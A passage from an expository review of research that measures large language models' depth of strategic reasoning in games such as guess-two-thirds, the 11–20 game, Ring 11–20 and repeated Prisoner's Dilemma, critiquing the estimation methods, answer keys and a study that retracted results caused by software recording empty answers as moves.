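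A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, which is unlikely in a real group. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, lets players expect a mixture. It assumes that the number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution with average τ (tau), so the share of people who take *k* steps is

*f*(*k*) = τᵏ · exp(−τ) / *k*!

A player who takes *k* steps expects to meet only players who take fewer, in their true relative proportions. The expected share of players at step *j* is *f*(*j*) divided by the sum of *f*(0) to *f*(*k* − 1). Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give an example with τ = 1.5, where a player who takes two steps expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that,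 26.7, while a level-2 player guesses 22.2.

In their simplest form, both models assume that players never slip when they choose a best response. Quantal response drops this assumption, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. In the usual formula, the probability of action *a* is

exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*))

Here *U* is the expected payoff, the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and λ (lambda) is the player's precision. A Row player who expects 0.6 from Top and 2.1 from Bottom chooses Bottom 50% of the time with a precision of 0, 82% with a precision of 1, and 99.9% with a precision of 5. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose in this noisy way and have correct beliefs about each other's probabilities. The truncated version combines the noise with a limited number of reasoning steps.

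Researchers estimate depth from a model's choices. Suppose a model plays a game 30 times and picks A 24 times and B 6 times. For any τ, and any precision if the formula includes one, the theory assigns a probability to each action. The researcher calculates *p*(A)²⁴ × *p*(B)⁶, the probability of the observed choices, and searches for the τ that makes it largest. Economists call this maximum likelihood estimation. The resulting depth summarises the choices but does not prove that the model went through that many steps, since a guess of 22 can also come from memory.

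### Reasoning models and people in three games

Kader and Lee asked three standard models and three reasoning models for 100 responses each in the guess-two-thirds game, and compared the responses with data from published experiments on people. They also used two games that appear less often in the literature, so models have probably seen them less often in training.

In the two-person guessing game, each player has a separate range and target. For example, Player 1 picks a number from 100 to 900 and aims for half of Player 2's number, while Player 2 picks from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times Player 1's. At level 0, the average picks are 500 and 300. At level 1, Player 1 picks 150, and Player 2 aims for 750 but can only pick 500, the top of the range. At level 2, Player 1 picks half of 500, or 250. The picks move up and down from one level to the next, which makes the levels easier to tell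 apart. Each player played 16 such games.

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets an extra $20. A level-0 player makes the safe choice of 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

The table gives the average number of steps, τ, under the cognitive hierarchy model.

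| | Guess two thirds, 11 players | Two-person guessing | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee's conclusion that reasoning models often match or exceed people holds for the two guessing games, but people took far more steps than any model in the 11–20 game. Even in two-person guessing, only o1-preview came near three steps, and its 95% confidence interval (1.78 to 4.08) overlaps substantially with the interval for people (0.81 to 3.00). GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score for that game because they almost always failed to find the best response, even when Kader and Lee told them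 the opponent's number.

Some estimates also depend heavily on the theory used to calculate them. In the 11–20 game, the level-k model puts Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at about the same depth as people or deeper, while the cognitive hierarchy model gives it one step. The cognitive hierarchy model uses a single Poisson distribution, which cannot reproduce Gemini's answers because they clustered at separate levels. The estimate of zero steps for people in the first column is also odd, because their average guess of 37 is much closer to the one-step guess of 33 than to the zero-step guess of 50, though the estimate's confidence interval extends to 1.09.

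Small changes to the guess-two-thirds game had large effects. When the target was four thirds of the average, guesses should have risen with each level of reasoning, from 50 to 67, 89 and then 100. Every model had answered questions about the rules correctly, but o1-preview's estimated level fell to 0.95 and all the others fell to zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had learned mostly from versions of the game in which the numbers go down. But people's estimated level was also only 0.36 with this target, so the change also makes the game harder for players who have not read the literature on it.

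With only two players, o1-preview's estimate rose to 7.09. If the two guesses are *a* and *b*, the target is two thirds of their average, or (*a* + *b*)/3, which is below the midpoint between them, so the lower guess always wins and 0 can never lose. A player who notices this shortcut can choose 0 without predicting the opponent's guess, so the 7.09 is evidence that o1-preview found the shortcut, not that it took seven steps of reasoning about someone else. Alekseenko and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and both sizes of GPT-4o, and all five models missed it. Most people in an earlier experiment missed it too, with only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making choosing 0.

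Feedback helped the models a lot. When each played ten rounds with ten copies of itself and saw the average after every round, all except Gemini 1.5 Flash got close to the equilibrium, and the reasoning models got there faster. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that several types of agent started between levels 0 and 1, lower than people do, and also moved towards equilibrium over repeated rounds.

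### How depth varies with the game and the prompt

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated depth of reasoning across a wider range of games. They tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 trials of each, and fitted the truncated version of quantal response equilibrium. The games included zero-sum contests, coordination problems, versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and games in which players were unsure of the payoffs. Counting ties, o3-mini had the greatest depth in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek R1 in five.

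No model reasoned deeply about the other player in every game. The estimated depth for o1 ranged from 4.74 in a competitive game to 0.07 in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. R1 scored 0.08 in that competitive game and 3.55 in a cooperative one. Granite 3.1 MoE, a small model with 3 billion parameters, had a higher estimate than o1 in all three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

That last result may have little to do with reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every level above 0 defects, so the fitted depth mostly measures how consistently a model defects. The estimate of 0.14 for o1 in the standard version corresponds to cooperating about 43% of the time. The model may not have worked out that defecting gives a higher payoff, or it may have worked this out and cooperated anyway.

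Jia and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the three leading models. In nearly every case, o1 compared the worst outcomes of its actions and chose the action whose worst outcome was best, sometimes assuming that the opponent wanted to hurt it. This method gave o1 its highest depth, and it is sound in a zero-sum game because hurting o1 is in the opponent's interest. But it is also the method of the cautious Row player, who never considers what Column wants. R1 usually began by asking what would be best for the opponent, and o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it. Both wrote more than o1 about what the opponent would do, although by depth alone o1 would look like the best reasoner about opponents in the competitive games.

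Many of the individual depth estimates are also close to arbitrary. If a player's precision is 0, every action is equally likely at every depth, so any τ fits the choices equally well. Jia and colleagues report precisions of 0.000 for many combinations of model and game. GLM-4's precision was 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, yet its estimated depths in those games range from 0.17 to 1.49. In one game with uncertain payoffs, o1 and Claude 3 Opus were among five models that tied for the highest depth, 4.225, but both had a precision of 0.000.

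Asking models to think step by step had no consistent effect on their reasoning depth. In the competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's depth from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. In the cooperative game, it lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 3.39 to 0.27. This was a general instruction, unlike "K-Level Reasoning" prompts, where the model must first work out the opponent's choice. Giving a model a persona usually made less difference. A female persona raised GPT-4o's depth by 0.27 and Claude 3 Opus's by 0.15, and Jia and colleagues see such shifts as signs of bias. However, they tested more than 200 combinations of model and trait, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten would look significant by chance.

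Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, argue for measuring a player's depth of reasoning because payoffs can be misleading. In one of their examples, a player who chooses at random earns 3 on average, while an opponent who perfectly predicts this random play and best-responds to it earns only 0.5. They had six models, none of them reasoning models, play 15 two-player games against each other for 30 rounds. Four were classic games and 11 had randomly generated payoffs.

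In CHBench, the average number of reasoning steps for six models, estimated with the cognitive hierarchy model, ranged from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o. These figures are hard to compare with those for reasoning models, because the CHBench models had to answer with a single number, without writing out any reasoning. Showing them the results of earlier rounds raised all six averages to between 1.07 and 1.32. Part of this gain may be because the task became simpler, since a player who has seen the opponent's past moves can respond to them without thinking through the opponent's incentives.

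Liu and colleagues also let each model discuss the game with another copy of itself acting as an adviser. Reasoning depth fell for five of the six models, and GPT-4o mini's dropped from 0.61 to 0.05. Liu and colleagues suggest that cooperative models took the adviser's advice too readily.

### Changing who the opponents are

A player should take fewer steps of reasoning against a beginner than against an expert. In CHBench, a model's estimated level hardly changed from one opponent to another, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that their measure is reliable. But models without a record of earlier rounds could not have adjusted, because they had no way to tell their opponents apart. Models with a record could have adjusted but had little reason to, because most of their opponents played at about the same level.

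A more direct test is to tell the model who the other players are. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the guess-two-thirds game and described the other players as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model answered 50 times per description. For 21 of them, the median guess was typically about 20 against humans, which is close to two steps of reasoning, and lower against AI models. Twelve of these, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped to a median of 0 against AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median fell less, from 20 against humans to 9 against other AI models and 7.5 against models like itself.

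Kim put the other seven models in a separate group because they adjusted weakly, inconsistently or not at all. Four of them had the same median for all three descriptions of the other players: 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano. Each of these is a textbook answer for some level of reasoning. Alekseenko and colleagues cite research by Fehr and Huck, who similarly found that people below a certain level of cognitive ability do not adapt to their opponents' sophistication.

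Most of the adjustment came from models distinguishing humans from machines. Among the 21 models that adjusted, the typical guess fell by an average of 15.6 points when the opponents changed from humans to AI models, and by only about 1 more point when they became models "like you". A model could have learned from ordinary text that computers reason further than people do. The results are therefore better evidence that the description of an opponent affects how many steps a model takes than of self-awareness, which is how Kim interprets the adjustment. Responding to that description is a basic requirement for reasoning about a particular player.

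Alekseenko and colleagues varied both the rules and the groups of opponents across 16 scenarios taken from classic experiments. Their five models gave 50 responses to each scenario. The models changed their guesses in the expected directions but were systematically closer to equilibrium than the people in the original experiments, as though they assumed more sophisticated opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment with several versions of the beauty contest, in which people expected language models to play rationally.

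### Fixed levels and the last round

Teo's theory that models retrieve textbook solutions is similar to Teo's account of their depth of reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, proposes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning associated with the type of game, that the model's size determines this level, and that the model uses the same level in every round. Teo tested only the Qwen 2.5 family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and asked for answers without written reasoning.

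In the guess-two-thirds game, larger models gave lower guesses, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes. The remaining four were in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. One of the excluded models, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 in a heavily compressed version and 39 in an uncompressed one, so size alone did not determine its guess. The other, the largest model, guessed 44.44 almost every time. This is less than one step from 50 but exactly two steps from 100. The average cannot be above 100, so the target cannot be above 66.7, and if nobody guesses more than that, the target cannot be above 44.4. The model may therefore have reasoned further than Teo's scale indicates.

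The evidence that levels stay fixed comes from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. People start by giving about half their tokens, and in the data Teo used, they gave 0.91 fewer each round. For Qwen models of every size, the average contribution rose slightly over the rounds. When told in the prompt that the current round was the last, the largest model still gave its usual amount at all but one randomness setting.

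This last result matters because of an argument called backward induction. In the final round of a repeated game, nobody can punish a selfish choice later, so a player who cares only about payoffs has no reason to cooperate. If everyone expects selfishness in the final round, there is no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game but do not reason back from its end. But the largest model did adjust to the other players. When Teo told it what they would give on average, it gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, much as people do.

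Larger and newer models do change their behaviour at the end of a game when they know its length. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also fell to zero. People typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

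Not all the models in Affonso's study collapsed to defection in the last round, although Teo describes them that way. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time at the start and still did so 57% of the time in round ten. Its decline may partly reflect retaliation, since it rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just defected, and some of the fixed programs it played against always defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, so its cooperation could hardly fall at the end.

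Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those in the draft. The Gemini results fit this, but Affonso's models also differed from Qwen 2.5 in their training and played different games. Claude's cooperation is harder to classify. It mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso thinks it may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not apply backward induction here. Affonso ran the frontier models through each game only once against each opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

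### Taking more steps than the opponent

In the guess-two-thirds game, the best number depends on what the others choose. If a large group of people averages about 37, the target is about 24.5. A player who guesses the equilibrium, 0, loses to anyone who guesses between 0 and 49. A player who takes four steps guesses 10 and loses to anyone between 10 and 39. Both players reason further than most people, but lose because they overestimate how far others reason.

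By this standard, the models in Kim's experiment that guessed 20 to 22 against humans did well. The models in Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment guessed a little too low. Teo gives their average guess as about 18, compared with 37 for people. A guess of 18 is nearer the target than the average person's, but it would lose to a guess of 22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) directly tests whether models can predict real players by having them play against recorded guesses from people on MobLab, an online platform for economic games.

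Reasoning too far can lower a player's score even more in a repeated game. Suppose the opponent in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma plays tit-for-tat, one of the programs Affonso used, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With the usual payoffs, a player who follows backward induction and defects from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects only in the last gets 32. Starting to defect one round earlier lowers this to 30, because tit-for-tat does not reason back from the end of the game and would have kept cooperating.

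## Can a player's choice show how deeply it reasoned?

In a ten-round game against a tit-for-tat opponent, a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects may have worked out that the opponent does not reason back from the end of the game. But a player who likes cooperating, and gets greedy once the opponent can no longer retaliate, would make the same ten choices. Any estimate of reasoning depth based on choices has this problem, and it is worse in some games than in others.

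### When different levels choose the same action

Suppose two players divide ten coins. Each demands a number without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If a level-0 player demands 7, a level-1 player expects this and demands the remaining 3, and a level-2 player expects 3 and demands 7. In general, if level 0 demands *s* from a pool of *q* coins, level 1 demands *q* − *s*, and level 2 demands *q* − (*q* − *s*), which is *s*. Someone who sees a demand for 7 can't tell whether the player took two steps of reasoning or none.

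Zhang and Sarkar (2026) simplified this example from a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, they also give a general version of it. They argue that a game can reveal depth only if every level, up to the deepest one of interest, leads to a different action, a condition they call level-*k* distinguishability. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition because every level above 0 defects.

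When players at different levels make the same choice, asking what they expect others to do can help tell them apart. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) used data from 394 students who chose among ten complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and said how likely they thought others were to choose each one. Two students might both choose to defect in every round, but one who thinks the others pick strategies at random is at level 1, while one who expects everyone else to defect in every round is at level 2.

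### The 11–20 money-request game

In the 11–20 game, a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Arad and Rubinstein designed the game so that each choice would correspond to one level of reasoning, from 20 at level 0 down to 11 at level 9.

In Arad and Rubinstein (2012), *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, 74% of 108 economics students asked for 17, 18 or 19. When the students explained their choices afterwards, most of those who had picked these numbers described reasoning like that of levels 1 to 3. But 20% of the students had asked for 16 or less, and many of them said they had guessed. Nobody who chose a number from 11 to 15 described five or more steps. Each of those numbers matches a level, so a researcher who saw only the choices could have credited someone who guessed 11 with nine steps of reasoning.

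A player who follows the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium would also look like a deep reasoner, because the equilibrium puts half of the probability on 15 and 16. Which level a number indicates also depends on the theory. Using the cognitive hierarchy model, Arad and Rubinstein estimated that the students took 2.36 steps of reasoning on average. With that average, players who take three or four steps both do best by asking for 17.

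*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from early 2024 on the game, with 1,000 sessions each. GPT-4 and most of the others nearly always chose 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5 spread its answers over every number. In a variant that also paid the bonus for choosing 20 against 11, GPT-3.5 shifted towards 12, which would be level 8. It is unlikely to have reasoned that much further than GPT-4, and answers spread over the whole range look more like guesses. GPT-4 also appeared to reason less deeply when the instructions for the same game were in Chinese rather than English.

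A low level can also mislead, because it may reflect how the player expects the opponent to reason. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, describe a player who has thought three steps ahead in a version of this game. The player understands why someone might ask for 17, but has a reason to do so only if the opponent is likely to ask for 18. The observed level is therefore a lower bound on how deeply the player can reason.

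One solution is to control what the player believes about the opponent. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) told people they were playing against fully rational computer players. The same people showed deeper reasoning in these games than when they played against choices that other people had made.

### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar wanted a game that separates many levels and could not have been in any model's training data. They combined the money-request game with the ring games from Kneeland's *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (2015), which studied people. In ring games, each player's payoff depends on their own action and that of the next player around the ring. Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational, but only 22% also reasoned at least three orders deep about the rationality of others.

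In Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. Each player earns the number it chose, plus 10 if that number is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's, and another 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level below it.

- Level 1 expects 20 from both neighbours and chooses 17, which earns 17 + 10 = 27.
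- Level 2 expects 17 and chooses 14, which earns 24.
- Level 3 expects 14 and chooses 11, which earns 21, still one more than a safe 20.
- Level 4 expects 11. Subtracting 3 again would give 8 and earn only 18. Choosing 18, which is 7 more than 11, earns 21.

Level 5 then chooses 15, and levels 6 to 9 choose 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 returns to 20, so the game distinguishes levels 0 to 9.

A player who notices the first few numbers falling by 3 could continue the pattern without thinking about anyone's incentives. The jump from 11 up to 18 catches this shortcut, because continuing the pattern would give 8, 5 and 2, which are all wrong. Zhang and Sarkar's other three games have no such check before level 10, because their sequences rise or fall by the same amount each time.

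The first of these games is an 11–20 game with new numbers. Players choose from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for choosing exactly 1 less, so a level-0 player chooses 70 and each further level chooses 2 less. The second is an all-pay auction for a prize of 12, in which both players pay their bids of 0 to 10, win or lose. A level-0 player bids nothing, and each further level bids one more. The third is a version of the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If their demands exceed the prize, the player who demanded less still gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player demands all 20, and each further level demands one less, down to 11 at level 9 and then 9 at level 10.

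### Telling a model how deep its opponent is

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The correct reply is always one level above the opponent, so the target depths were 1 to 10. Each model faced every opponent 20 times in every game.

In one condition, the prompt told the model how its opponent reasoned. This fixed the model's belief about its opponent, as Chen and colleagues' computer players had done for people, so each trial had a single correct answer. Three of the models gave that answer in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in only 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one level of the target in at least 91%.

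To find out why, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the numbers that each model wrote in its reasoning. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the model should write 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 and 60, and then choose 58. Sonnet's steps were correct, but it took the wrong number of them. In this example, a model that stopped one step early would expect the opponent to choose 62 and would choose 60 itself, which is the opponent's actual move.

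Sonnet fell one level short only at depths above 4, the same point at which the prompt's wording changed, so the errors may come from the wording rather than a limit on how deeply it can reason. Up to level 3, the prompt described the opponent in words, such as a "basic strategic thinker" who assumes the other player is naive. From level 4 on, it gave the level as a number and explained that each level responds to the one below. A model that miscounts by one whenever it gets a number, and is otherwise perfect, would be exact in 40% of trials, close to Sonnet's score. Zhang and Sarkar accept that their design can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth. A hard limit is unlikely, though, because Sonnet scored 81% in the modified 11–20 game when it had to work out the opponent's level for itself, compared with 49% when it was told the level.

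Qwen and DeepSeek scored 86% to 87% in Ring 11–20, so they can't have just kept subtracting 3. This is good evidence that they can work out many best responses in a row in an unfamiliar game. It is weaker evidence of theory of mind, because the prompt described how the opponent thinks.

### Inferring the level from past moves

In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the opponent, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with a quantal response formula. An opponent above level 0 was always most likely to choose the action for its level, but it could choose others. They used three noise settings. The table gives accuracy in percent when the models were told the opponent's level and when they saw moves generated with the least noise.

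| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three models | Shown 30 moves: all four models | Shown 30 moves: ideal payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0 | 88.5–91.0 | 80.5–90.5 | 80 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1 | 71.1–86.7 | 55.0–65.6 | 44 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 | 87.5–92.5 | 10.0–18.0 | 10 |
| Nash demand | 49.0 | 83.5–88.0 | 0.5–2.5 | 0 |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when models have to infer the opponent's level, but the last column suggests that much of the drop comes from the scoring. That column, which follows from their formula, shows how often a player would be scored correct if it knew the opponent's exact probabilities and always chose the action with the highest expected payoff. Such a player would never be scored correct on a Nash demand trial.

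The reason is that the key assumes the opponent will certainly choose its most likely action. In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41% of the time and usually something lower otherwise. The key's answer, 18, almost always earns nothing unless the opponent demands 19 or 20, so its expected payoff is about 5.9, compared with about 10.5 for demanding 15. In the auction, the best bid against most of these opponents is one higher than the key's answer. This would explain why the models were within one level in 78% to 90% of auction trials but rarely exact.

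The most extreme case involves level-0 opponents, whose past moves were random. In the auction, a bid of 10 has the highest expected payoff against random bids. A player can find this with one simple calculation, but 10 is also the bid that corresponds to ten steps of reasoning.

In 64 of 80 trials of the modified 11–20 game at the greatest depth, the models chose 70 instead of the answer key's 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 default, since the models had correctly identified the opponent's usual choice. But 50 earns more than 70 only if the opponent chooses 52 more than about 83% of the time, and these opponents did so about 76% of the time, so the models may well have judged the risk correctly.

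In this condition, the score can also overstate how deeply a player reasoned. A player who sees that the opponent usually chooses 60 can reply with 58 after a single step, without asking why the opponent chooses 60. The score counts 58 as depth 6, but most of that depth comes from the opponent's choice.

### Does writing about the opponent's expectations help?

The models sometimes wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice, such as "the opponent expects me to choose X". This is a second-order belief, and Zhang and Sarkar call it explicit mentalizing. They report that models did better in trials where they mentalized explicitly, and that better-performing models did so more often. The table covers all the trials with past moves, including the noisier ones. The last column combines the two accuracies, weighted by how often each model mentalized.

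| Model | Trials with mentalizing | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% | 17.6% |

The first claim holds for all four models. The second is wrong because Sonnet mentalized least but had the highest overall accuracy. The other three models also scored about the same, even though DeepSeek mentalized more than twice as often as Qwen.

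Even the first claim is only a correlation. Accuracy depended heavily on the game and the amount of noise, and a model may have been more likely to mention the opponent's expectations in easier trials. If such statements were common in the 11–20 game and rare in the Nash demand game, they would correlate with higher accuracy without causing it. Comparing trials within each game and noise level would help, and prompting for such statements in randomly chosen trials would be better. The answer key is also a problem because it rewards players who treat the opponent as a perfect level-*k* reasoner.

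### When the recorded move is not the model's

A score can also be wrong because of mistakes in the software or the analysis. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reexamined the transcripts of their earlier study and withdrew much of what they had reported. In that study, seven models played 1,855 games, including a bluffing game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an auction.

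In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, announces a number that should be at least as high, and decides which of the other player's announcements to challenge. The first version of the study defined payoffs that differed from those the models had played for. From the payoffs it defined, it calculated that a player with 3 or less should bluff 34% of the time, and it reported that the models converged to within 4% of this target. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since calculated an equilibrium for the real payoffs, in which such a player bluffs two thirds of the time.

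The apparent convergence was also an artifact of how the software handled empty answers. Each model could produce at most 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, per answer. Reasoning models often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software then silently recorded a fixed move that never counted as a bluff. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. Among non-empty answers, the bluffing rate rose from 57% to 64%, fell to 48% and ended at 52%.

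In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves were empty answers that the software recorded as defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had described Kimi K2 as showing "strategic defection timing" in the first version of their paper, but have since retracted its entire profile. In the auction, the software recorded the equilibrium bid by default, so a model that failed to answer seemed to play perfectly.

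The study's main result had been a correlation of −0.95 between models' ability to judge what a partner knows and their ability to reason recursively in the bluffing game. Only four models had enough valid answers in both games to test this again. Across those four, the correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85. With four models, the test can't produce a *p*-value below 0.083, so no result could have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rightly conclude that their data can't answer the question.

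The first version also reported that neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at all when the prompt described the bluffing game more formally. This was wrong because the analysis had counted missing data as zeros. In the corrected analysis, Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time however the game was worded, and GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to about two thirds with the more formal wording.

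The corrected study still reports each model's precision, the quantal response measure of how closely choices follow payoffs. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose that the formula for precision still uses the old, incorrect payoffs, and they advise against interpreting the result as a measure of rationality.

### How to read a depth score

The easiest check is to work out which action each level of reasoning leads to, since two levels that lead to the same action cannot get meaningfully different scores. This check rules out much of the published evidence, including the depths that Jia and colleagues fitted to single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the actions differ but follow a simple pattern, a high score may only show that the model found the pattern.

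The meaning of a score also depends on what information the model had about its opponent. If it had none, a low score may reflect an assumption that the opponent was simple. If it saw past moves, a high score may reflect the opponent's depth, and the answer key should be based on the best response to those moves.

A fitted depth or precision should also predict new choices better than a simple rule does. In the bluffing game, a single bluffing rate for each model did at least as well as both of the more complicated theories, equilibrium and quantal response.

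A study should report how many answers were empty or unreadable, and how the software handled them. Zhang and Sarkar counted a missing answer as wrong, but no model failed to answer in more than 0.7% of trials, so this problem can't explain their results. Large numbers of trials can also give false confidence, because repeated trials of the same game and opponent are not independent. When Zhang and Sarkar allowed for this, the margins of error for each model's accuracy typically became about four times as wide.

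A depth score may not apply beyond the game that produced it. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the choice of game can invalidate the inferred depth. Chen and colleagues report that Cerigioni's team found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in guessing games like guess-two-thirds. Chen and colleagues themselves found that levels were more stable when people knew they were facing rational computers, but even then only about 38% had the same level in both kinds of game. The Ring 11–20 scores are therefore weak grounds for predicting how deeply the same models would reason in a negotiation.

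## Does a model that predicts its opponent also respond to it?

A score based only on moves, like most of the depth scores, cannot show whether a player made a wrong move because it predicted wrongly or because it did not use a correct prediction. Several research groups have therefore asked models both to predict the other player's move and to choose their own.

### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

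In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play each other in 1,224 ten-round games, covering 144 types of two-by-two game. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The prompt gave the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds, and labelled the actions F and J. Each model had to answer with a single token, so it could not write out its reasoning.

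A model's score was its points divided by the points it would have earned if both players had always done what was best for it. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.992 in games where one outcome is best for both players and 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but 0.798 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models are good at games that reward self-interest and worse at coordination.

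These scores are only a rough guide, because the ideal assumes a partner who always gives way. In this version of Battle of the Sexes, a player gets 10 when both choose that player's favourite, 7 when both choose the other option, and nothing when they differ. Two players who take turns perfectly average 8.5, which gives a score of 0.85. The games against simple programs are better evidence.

People who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often settle into taking turns, so Akata and colleagues programmed a partner that alternates, starting with the option that gives GPT-4 more points. GPT-4 chose that option in all ten rounds. It matched its partner half the time and earned 50 points, when following the pattern would have earned 85. Renaming the options, reordering them and adding a cover story made no difference. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option,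 GPT-4 switched to choosing that one every time.

GPT-4 had picked up the pattern in its partner's moves. When asked during the game to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and when it only watched two other players play the same game, it was right from round 3.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4's play was less clearly a mistake. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the first defection. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving. But the program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned 10 points a round instead of 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 the program's plan in advance, it defected in every round, which is the best response. GPT-4 started cooperating again when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

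### Social chain-of-thought

Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 started alternating in round 5. If it chose its favourite in the first four rounds, as it had without the prompt, its total score rose from 50 to 71.

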